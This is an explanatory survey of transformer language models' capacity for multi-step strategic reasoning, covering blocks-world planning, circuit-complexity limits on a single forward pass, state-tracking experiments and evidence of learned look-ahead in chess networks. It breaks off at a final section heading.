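# How far transformer language models can reason strategically over many steps

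## What strategic reasoning asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a design researchers at Google introduced in 2017. People now want these models to do more than answer single questions. Running a software project, playing poker or negotiating a contract requires keeping a goal fixed over many decisions, often while dealing with other people who have their own goals. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting what others will do and adapting to it. Researchers disagree about how well transformers can do this over many steps, and part of the disagreement is about how transformers work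 inside.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to each token's vector. The layer computes the weight of each earlier token from the vectors themselves, so the vector for "it" can draw heavily on the noun that "it" stands for. A small network then reworks each vector separately, and the results go to the next layer.

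A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the model again. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe this loop in detail in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred forward passes.

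A model's depth is the number of layers that a signal passes through in a forward pass. The computer can work on all the tokens in a layer at the same time, but it has to run the layers in order because each needs the output of the one below. Computation in which each step has to wait for the previous one to finish is called serial computation. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that a standard transformer's fixed number of layers determines how much serial computation it can do in one pass. It uses the same number of layers for an easy sum as for a hard chess position. Researchers have proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that this rules out some computations.

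Signals in a forward pass also travel only upwards, from earlier layers to later ones. In a standard transformer, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, written text is the only path back, so the bottom layers can use what the top layer worked out on an earlier token only if the model wrote it down. This is why chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text and reads back before it answers, matters so much for strategic reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers).

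*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that strategic reasoning was virtually absent from standard models and appeared only with reasoning models. A footnote adds that later standard models are "not incapable" of it, so better training may be part of the explanation, alongside the longer written reasoning.

### Three blocks on a table

*Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2024) describes a planning problem by an initial state of the world, a set of actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds, and its length is the number of actions in it.

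The standard teaching example is the blocks world. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) analyses a version in which every block sits either on the table or on one other block. The only action is to move a single clear block (one with nothing on top of it) to the table or onto another clear block. In a three-block example, C starts on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

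Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, lists all 13 possible arrangements of three blocks. For each arrangement, the table gives the minimum number of moves needed to reach the goal and a first move on a shortest route.

| Arrangement | Fewest moves to goal | Best next move |
|---|---|---|
| A on B on C (the goal) | 0 | none |
| B on C; A alone | 1 | A onto B |
| A, B and C each on the table | 2 | B onto C |
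| B on A; C alone | 2 | B onto C |
| C on A; B alone (the start) | 3 | C to the table |
| C on B; A alone | 3 | C to the table |
| A on B; C alone | 3 | A to the table |
| A on C; B alone | 3 | A to the table |
| C on B on A | 3 | C to the table |
| B on C on A | 4 | B to the table |
| A on C on B | 4 | A to the table |
| B on A on C | 4 | B to the table |
| C on A on B | 4 | C to the table |

The shortest plan from the start is therefore to put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. A planner that splits the goal into its two parts and finishes one before starting the other needs five moves, because it has to undo its own work. If it begins with "A on B", it puts C on the table and A on B, but then B cannot go onto C because A is on top of it. If it begins with "B on C", it moves B at once and leaves A under two blocks. The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, who used it in the 1970s to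 show the weakness of planners that worked this way.

One way to avoid the trap is look-ahead, working out the consequences of possible future moves before choosing the present one. From the start there are 31 legal sequences of three moves, and exactly one ends at the goal. A computer can check all 31 instantly, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly as blocks are added. By Helmert's count, five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091.

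However, solving the puzzle does not prove that the solver looked ahead. Gupta and Nau give a simple rule that solves it without search. If a block can go straight to its final place, it goes there, and otherwise a misplaced clear block moves to the table. They also show that whenever a plan exists, one is easy to find by taking every tower apart and building the new ones from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of blocks grows. The difficulty comes from groups of blocks that are in one another's way, where a well-chosen move can free several at once. So a long plan is not necessarily hard to find, and a test that accepts any valid plan is much easier than one that requires the shortest.

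### What an opponent adds

In a two-player version of the blocks task, a builder restacks the blocks and an opponent can undo a single move, at a time the opponent chooses.

Suppose the builder blindly follows the written three-move plan. The builder puts C on the table, and the opponent puts it back on A. The next move in the plan, B onto C, is still legal, so the builder makes it. A is now at the bottom of the stack, under C and B, so the last move in the plan is impossible. The builder is now four moves from the goal, further than at the start.

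A builder who looks at the blocks after every turn and consults the table does far better. The interruption adds one move, whenever it comes. This builder follows a rule that gives a move for each state, rather than a fixed list of moves. *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (2011) contains a plan of this type for the same tower that works from every arrangement of the three blocks. Helmert likewise describes a board-game player's task as computing a strategy that determines a move in any position the game can reach.

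So far the builder has only had to react to the opponent, and the best first move is C to the table whether or not the opponent intends to interfere. That can change if the opponent may choose one particular move in advance and undo it every time. If the opponent chooses the move of C from A to the table, the builder can't use the direct route but can still reach the goal in four moves: C onto B, C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first of these would be wasted if the builder were playing alone. If the opponent chooses A onto B instead, the builder can't reach the goal, because every route to it ends with that move.

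The builder may not know what the opponent has chosen. Suppose the opponent blocks C's direct move to the table with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. Trying the direct route takes three moves if the opponent does nothing and five if the opponent blocks it (one wasted, then the four-move detour), for an average of 3 + 2*p*. The detour always takes four moves if the builder starts with it. The direct route is better when *p* is below one half, and the detour is better when *p* is above it. The right move depends on what the builder believes about the opponent, even though the arrangement of the blocks is the same.

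*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) divides strategic reasoning into two tasks. One is modelling the beliefs, intentions and abilities of others, which here means estimating *p*. The other is calculating the best decision given that model, which here means comparing 3 + 2*p* with 4. A language model could be good at one and poor at the other. The opponent may also be reasoning about the builder in the same way, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

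### Abilities that are easy to confuse

The example requires four abilities. Finding a plan means producing the three moves from a description of the start and the goal. State tracking means keeping an accurate record of where the blocks are after each move. Revising means noticing that C is back on A and working out a new plan. Anticipating means taking the opponent's likely choice into account before the opponent makes it. Discussions of whether language models "can plan" often treat these as one ability, even though a model may be good at one and bad at another.

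State tracking is the requirement most easily taken for granted. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The game requires a consistent record but no clever planning. In its fast mode, the model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. In its thinking mode, it settled on 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The second transcript shows that a model can write a fact down and still fail to use it. Single transcripts give no error rate, however, and the paper notes that other models may have been trained against this failure.

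*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, measures several of these abilities separately. In one test the model must produce a plan, in another it must predict the result of carrying out a given plan, and in a third it must make a new plan after an unexpected change. The paper's scores, for GPT-4 and an earlier model, are out of date, but the division is still useful. *PlanBench* has no opponent, so a high score is not evidence that a model can anticipate what someone else will do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses blocks problems to test reasoning models and recommends them as a test of forward thinking and state tracking.

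### Long texts and long chains of steps

A long piece of writing is also easily mistaken for a long piece of reasoning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku puzzles. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as a single hard one. Extra processors speed up work on the easy puzzles, because a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but they don't help much with the hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others. The paper calls the first kind of problem wide and the second deep.

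The same contrast exists with blocks. Solving the three-block puzzle on a hundred separate tables takes 300 moves and a long document to record them, but no move depends on more than two earlier ones. A single problem with 300 moves, each possible only after the one before, fills a document of similar length but is far more vulnerable to error, because one mistake can invalidate every move after it. A question with a one-word answer, such as "Which block is on top after these 300 moves?", can also depend on a long chain of moves. Liu and colleagues caution that their argument concerns problems in general. Particular cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

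When a problem has no shortcut, the serial computation has to happen somewhere, and in a language model there are three places for it:

- **In the layers**, during a single forward pass. The number of layers limits it.
- **In the written chain of thought**, where each new token starts another pass that can build on what the model has already written.
- **In layers that the model uses repeatedly.** A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Some related designs use latent reasoning, which carries the reasoning from step to step in vectors and leaves out the text.

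The written chain and the reused layers also differ in how many operations they can do at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) represents a computation as a network of small operations, some of which need the results of others. A chain of thought can go through the operations one at a time. A looped model can do all the operations on one level at once, so it needs only as many loops as there are levels. On the hundred tables, a written chain would list 300 moves, while a looped model could in principle finish in the number of loops needed for a single three-move puzzle. This describes what such models are able to compute, but training may not produce a model that does it.

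### What a test score measures

Liu and colleagues treat a model as an architecture plus a procedure for running it, so the same transformer with and without a chain of thought counts as two different models. Anyone reading test results also has to consider the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools and legal moves, because it can do some of what the test is meant to measure. If the harness shows the position of the blocks after every move, the model hardly needs to track the state. If it lists the legal moves, the model cannot attempt an impossible one. If it reports an error and allows another attempt, a model that never finds the plan in advance may still reach the goal by correcting itself.

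Scoring rules also affect the results. In *PlanBench*, a program extracts the plan from the model's answer and marks the answer wrong if it cannot find one, so a formatting problem can be counted as a planning failure. In one example that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 used six actions where four would have been enough, but the answer counted as a success because the test asked for any valid plan. Plan length also depends on the test's conventions. *PlanBench* counts picking up a block and putting it down as separate actions, so the three-move solution above would count as six actions.

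## How much a fixed stack of layers can compute in one pass

When a model answers a question without first writing any reasoning, it must do all its computation in one forward pass. Theorists study the limits of a pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates in which signals run from input to output and never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total amount of work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how much of that work must be done in sequence.

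### A pass as a shallow circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how to convert a transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. Attention first compares each token's vector with the others. These comparisons are independent, so a circuit can do them all at once. Attention then adds up the vectors, using the results of the comparisons as weights. A circuit can do this addition in a fixed number of steps, however many vectors there are, if it has threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least a given number of them are on. Finally, a lookup table three gates deep can replace the small network that transforms each vector.

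This construction turns a transformer with *d* layers into a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*, where *s* is the fixed depth of the part that does the adding. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200*s*. The depth does not depend on the length of the input, so a prompt ten times as long needs many more gates at each level of the circuit but no more levels.

The proof assumes that, for an input of *n* tokens, the values inside the model use only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of bits. With this precision, a vector can record a position in the text but can't hold a complete copy of a long input. The assumption matters because earlier proofs showed that transformers with unlimited precision have the full power of a general-purpose computer. Merrill and Sabharwal consider their version more realistic because hardware at the time used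 16 or 32 bits for each number, while GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens.

### TC0, NC1 and what nobody has proved

TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't change with input length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. It includes taking a majority vote and adding a list of numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also requires the circuits to be uniform, which means that one simple program can produce the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, the wiring could contain the answers to problems that no computer can solve.

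In the class NC1, each gate takes only two inputs, but circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the input allows a few more levels. A typical NC1 problem is working out whether a long nested logical formula is true. Yuan and colleagues note that NC1 includes everything in TC0. Most researchers think it also includes problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

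Given the precision assumption, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve any problem outside TC0 in one pass. Applying this result to a particular problem requires knowing that the problem is outside TC0, and that usually rests on an unproved belief. For example, they list solving a system of linear equations as out of reach, but in a footnote they assume that TC0 differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, their theorem would still be true, but it would no longer rule out the state-tracking problems described below.

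A few of the conclusions are firmer. The list includes the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all the ways of pairing its rows with its columns. Merrill and Sabharwal note an existing proof that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a stricter definition of uniformity. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), shows that transformers satisfy the stricter definition too. Together, the two results show that transformers can't compute the permanent in one pass, without relying on any conjecture about complexity classes.

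### Following a chain of links

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is not necessarily limited to one step of reasoning per layer. Suppose a prompt describes a tower of blocks in scattered facts ("A is on B", "B is on C") and asks which block is 16 places below A. A model that followed one link per layer would need at least 16 layers.

A faster method works out the answer for every block at the same time. Each block's vector starts out holding the name of the block directly below it. In the next layer, A's vector draws on B's, which holds C, so A's vector now holds the block two places down. Every other block's vector is updated the same way, so C's now holds the block two places below C. In the layer after that, A's vector draws on C's and gets the block four places down. The next two layers reach 8 and 16 places down. Computer scientists call this pointer doubling. A chain of 1,024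 links takes ten doublings, one per layer, compared with 1,024 layers for the naive method.

In most language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the direction of the links matters. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, designed a task in which every link leads backwards. The model starts at the last letter of a string. On each hop, it finds the previous place where its current letter appeared and moves to the letter just after that place. In "baebcabebdea" the first hop leads from the final *a* to a *b*, and the second from that *b* to a *c*. They proved that log₂ *k* + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for *k* hops, so 6 layers are enough for 16 hops and 11 layers for 1,000.

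Sanford and colleagues then trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. The six-layer model did well at every number of hops, the five-layer model managed up to 8, and the four-layer model up to 4. The trained models' attention patterns resembled the intermediate links of the mathematical construction, which suggests that the models had learned something like pointer doubling. They argue that no transformer of modest width can solve this task with much less than logarithmic depth, but their argument relies on a conjecture about how many rounds of communication a network of computers needs to tell one large ring from two smaller ones.

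In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) give finer bounds for a given number of layers. They model a pass as a set of rules for how information moves between tokens. The first layer joins the two halves of each fact, and later layers join facts that share an element. Under these rules, a model with *L* layers can follow 2^(L−1) − 1 steps whatever the order of the facts, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps if the order is favourable.

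| Layers | One step per layer after the first | Any order of facts | Best order of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |
| 10 | 9 | 511 | 9,841 |

The larger figure is possible because a stretch of the chain can grow at both ends at once. In a four-step problem, if the third fact appears in the text after the second and the fourth, its vector can collect both of them in a single layer. To test this, Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer model, which solved all of the three-step problems, 46.1% of the four-step problems and 25.1% of the five-step problems. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90% when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% in the other orders. The third fact comes last of the three in a third of random orderings, which would give an average of about 43%, close to the measured result. The bounds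 assume that information moves according to the paper's rules and that vectors are large enough to hold everything they collect, so a model that moved information in some other way could fall outside them.

### Five cups and a list of shuffles

In state tracking, unlike in following links, the facts change as the model reads. The standard theoretical test resembles the shell game. The model reads a list of shuffles of five cups in a row and has to say where each cup ends up. Two shuffles in succession are equivalent to a single shuffle, so the whole list can be reduced to one. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations that combine in this way a group, and they call the task of reducing a list to a single operation the group's word problem. Many experiments use A5, the group of 60 shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps.

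The difficulty of tracking shuffled cups depends on how many there are. With two cups, the only shuffle that changes anything is a swap, so the answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a shallow circuit can compute by counting. The problem with three objects is still in TC0, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. With five, it no longer reduces to counting. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, a result that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses to study what transformers can do without a chain of thought. A fixed-depth threshold circuit that solved the five-cup problem for shuffles of every length would show that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more identical objects through a video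 is at least as hard as the five-cup problem.

If the depth may grow a little, the problem becomes easy. The shuffles must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so a circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. For 1,024 shuffles, this takes ten rounds. Each combination is a lookup in a 60 × 60 table. The same method works for the three blocks on a table. Each move is a rule that turns each of the 13 arrangements into another one, or leaves it alone if the move is illegal, and two moves in a row combine into a single rule of the same kind.

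Li and colleagues looked for this grouping in trained models. They changed the first shuffle in a list, which changed the answer, and then copied some internal vectors from the original run back into the model at a chosen layer. If the model updated the cups' positions token by token, the stretch of text whose vectors they had to restore to recover the original answer would grow steadily from layer to layer. It grew exponentially, as it should if the model combines neighbouring groups. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and used grouping only for the rest. This mixed method tended to be less reliable on long lists. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance.

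### Adding layers compared with adding width

If the grouping method needs more rounds for longer lists, a model needs more layers to handle them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that depth proportional to log *n* is enough for every regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading from left to right, and the five-cup problem is an example. Their construction uses 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By that formula 32 layers are enough for lists of 64 symbols and 80 layers for lists of 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which is what the formula yields without the rounding.)

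Making the layers wider doesn't have the same effect. The same paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length. It also stays within TC0 if the input is padded with blank tokens, although *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that with enough of them it can compute everything in TC0.

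To see whether training follows the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of A5 shuffles, each up to 1,024 shuffles long. They measured how many shuffles each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. One series of models had a width of 512 and depths from 6 to 24 layers, and the other had a depth of 6 and widths from 128 to 1,024. For the best models in the first series, depth *d* and number of shuffles *n* fitted the line *d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8, which puts 6 layers at about 23 shuffles, 12 layers at 55 and 24 layers at roughly 310. Adding about five layers doubled the number of shuffles a model could track. In the second series, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one.

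That last figure is extrapolated from only four widths, so it is best treated as illustrating the trend. The match between theory and training is still impressive, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites these experiments as a sign that logarithmic depth might be necessary for training transformers to track certain systems.

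A second result in the 2025 paper bears more directly on planning. Given a map of points and connections, a transformer of logarithmic depth can decide whether any route leads from one point to another. The method again relies on doubling, since a route of up to eight steps exists between two points if some midpoint lies within four steps of both. By the paper's formula, 32 layers can handle a map with 128 points. But the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens for a map with *n* points, or more than two million for 128 points, and some of its attention has to cover later text. The result shows what is possible in principle, but it is hard to imagine a language model doing it this way.

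### A lower bound without conjectures

The negative results so far mostly rely on the belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. Researchers had avoided such assumptions only for very shallow models. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that must combine two lookups. For example, one list gives each person's locker, another gives the key to each locker, and the question is which key a given person needs. The layer must sometimes fail if its vectors carry too few bits for the length of the lists. For a layer with 32 attention heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, failure on some inputs becomes unavoidable at roughly 5,300 people.

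Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of argument to any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of *L* lookups. The lists needed last come first in the prompt, and every lookup after the first also depends on a detail that appears only at the very end. The tokens in the lists can't use that detail because it comes after them, so the model can't combine the lookups in advance and pointer doubling fails. Chen and colleagues proved that a model with *L* layers can't solve the task unless it is very wide, while a small model with *L* + 1 layers can. A transformer whose tokens can use the whole text needs only about log *L* layers. Moving the details to the front of the prompt should have much the same effect, because every list could then use them.

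The theorem is a real advance, but it doesn't apply to models of practical size. It applies when the number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number, is at most *n* to the power 1/2^(4L). With two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06. The product for the layer in the locker example is 65,536, so the theorem would apply to a two-layer model of that width only with at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

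Two later papers extend the result. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that adding many layers of linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation, does not make up for one missing layer of full attention on the same task. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) assumes that precision stays fixed as the input grows, and proves that each additional layer then makes some new problem solvable. In its experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers trained models needed.

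### Where planning and games belong

Deciding whether a plan exists is close to deciding whether a route exists on a map whose points are states of the world and whose connections are actions. But a planning problem rarely comes with the map written out. A problem about stacking ten blocks takes a few lines to describe, but a map of the blocks' possible arrangements would have tens of millions of points. In STRIPS, the standard language for planning problems, a state is a list of facts that are true or false. A hundred such facts allow 2^100 states, and the shortest plan can be long enough to pass through a large share of them.

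Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Chess is harder still if the board can be any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is then EXPTIME-complete, provided no rule ends long games in a draw, so the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the board. Each class in the table below includes the ones above it.

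| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Threshold circuits of fixed depth | Adding a list of numbers |
| NC1 | Two-input gates, logarithmic depth | Five cups and a list of shuffles |
| P | Time bounded by a fixed power of the input length | Finding any plan in the blocks world |
| NP | Quick checking of a proposed answer | Whether a blocks-world plan of a given length exists |
| PSPACE | Memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length | STRIPS planning in general |
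| EXPTIME | Exponential time | Chess on a board of any size |

Nobody has proved that a fixed-depth transformer must fail at the five-cup problem, but mathematicians have proved that uniform TC0 is smaller than PSPACE and EXPTIME, so such a transformer cannot solve general planning or generalised chess at every size. As far as anyone knows, nothing else can do so in a reasonable time either, including conventional chess programs and people. Planning is hard in the worst case, and these results give no reason to think that transformers are especially bad at it.

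The comparison in the middle of the table is more informative about strategic reasoning. Suppose someone writes out every position of a game and every legal move between them. With only one player, finding a route to a winning position takes logarithmic depth. With an opponent, deciding who wins is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that logarithmic depth cannot solve such problems unless every problem in P can be solved very quickly in parallel, which few researchers believe. The doubling trick fails because it relies on passing through a midpoint. The player needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make, and each reply leads somewhere different, so there may be no midpoint the player can count on reaching.

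### From the theorem to a real model

These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show that a language model cannot plan ten moves ahead in a single pass. A chessboard has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so in principle a large enough table could contain the best move in each, and no result about TC0 rules that out. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that transformers may easily solve the problems the theorems cover when the input is small.

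Depth alone is also a weak constraint at practical sizes. With 100 layers, pointer doubling could in theory follow a chain far longer than any text. Even at the slower rate measured on A5 shuffles, 100 layers could handle lists of about 18 million shuffles, although no one has tested lists near that length. So if a large model loses track after 20 shuffles in one pass, a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

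A better explanation may be that training does not find the efficient method. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, and the experiments that confirm them used small models trained on a single task. Tian and colleagues concentrated on three-layer models because deeper ones were much harder to train on their task. A general-purpose model is trained on ordinary text, where long lists of shuffles are rare, and it presumably needs some of its layers to interpret the prompt.

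The theorems are also about exact answers, which matter more in some tasks than in others. In the five-cup problem, a nearly correct calculation is useless because one wrong shuffle can move every cup. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that guessing does not get around the limit either if a slightly stronger form of the TC0 conjecture holds, because there is then a ceiling on how often any fixed-depth circuit can be right about random lists. Choosing a chess move is more forgiving, since several moves may be good enough and a player who recognises familiar patterns can often find one without calculating very far.

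The circuit theorem covers only a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their formal setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, so the limit does not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

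## Looking ahead inside the layers

Theorems about circuits describe what a transformer could compute in one pass with suitable weights. To find out what trained networks do, researchers change something inside them and observe how the output changes. Some of the clearest evidence comes from chess networks. These aren't language models, but several are transformers, they choose moves without generating intermediate text, and a conventional chess program can supply the right answers.

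### Strong chess without a search

A conventional chess program plays out many possible continuations, evaluates the resulting positions, and works back to find the move with the best outcome against good replies. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play without this kind of search. They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

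They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict these estimates. During a game, the software runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies. The network still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorised answers can't explain the score.

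A network can learn from the results of search in this way because chess positions have a lot in common. Whenever its estimate differs from Stockfish's, training adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. Over billions of examples, the weights come to encode features that predict the result of a search, such as an exposed king with several attackers nearby. The network can then use the same features in a position it has never seen. The computation-heavy search happens in advance, and each move in a real game takes only a few dozen passes.

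*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, repeats this cycle. Its network proposes moves, a search guided by those proposals tests them, and training then shifts the network's proposals towards the moves that the search examined most. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's later transformers, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better than their own at a similar size and with less computation.

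The network also imitates Stockfish imperfectly. With the same 50 milliseconds per move, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles and had a rating of 2713 against programs. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, and when several moves win, they all get the top score, so it may switch between winning plans without finishing any. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

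They also compared smaller networks that had the same number of parameters but different depths. Puzzle accuracy fell from 54.7% with 2 layers to 40.5% with 4, then rose to 79.5% with 8 and stayed near that level with 16 (81.3%) and 32 (79.5%). More layers might let a network run more steps of an internal search, but they might equally help it recognise more complicated patterns. Playing strength alone can't show which is happening.

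### A move two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network. The version they studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With one pass per move and no outside search, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

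Their main test was activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another and which Li and colleagues also used on lists of shuffles. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network was little affected. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's vector, at one layer, with the corresponding vector from the altered version. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that Leela plays the correct move to the probability that it doesn't.

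At layer 10, replacing the vector for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Leaving out that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the vector for the most influential remaining square in each puzzle cut the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

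They also found a route the information takes through the network. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, and one of them controls how much the first move's square draws on the second move's square in a particular attention head. Setting that single weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier that read the network's vectors identified with 92% accuracy where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

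This is strong evidence of look-ahead in the puzzles Jenner and colleagues chose, but they deliberately chose puzzles that are hard to solve without it. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

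Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead the same network looks and whether it compares alternative lines. He found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, but the classifiers were less accurate for more distant moves, and the fourth seemed to be near the limit. He then selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the network weighs alternatives.

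The opponent's moves are harder to find inside the network. Squares used only for the opponent's reply had no significant direct effect in any of Cruz's groups of puzzles, although classifiers could recover some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

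Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it found. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose after each layer if the remaining layers did nothing. Its playing rating was 1117 with three layers left and 2268 at the end. They also collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output had a different one. In 87.3% of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

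Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the vectors in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this adjustment, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides what the network has calculated. The explanation is plausible, but in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general push towards attacking moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles.

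### A rhyme chosen before the line

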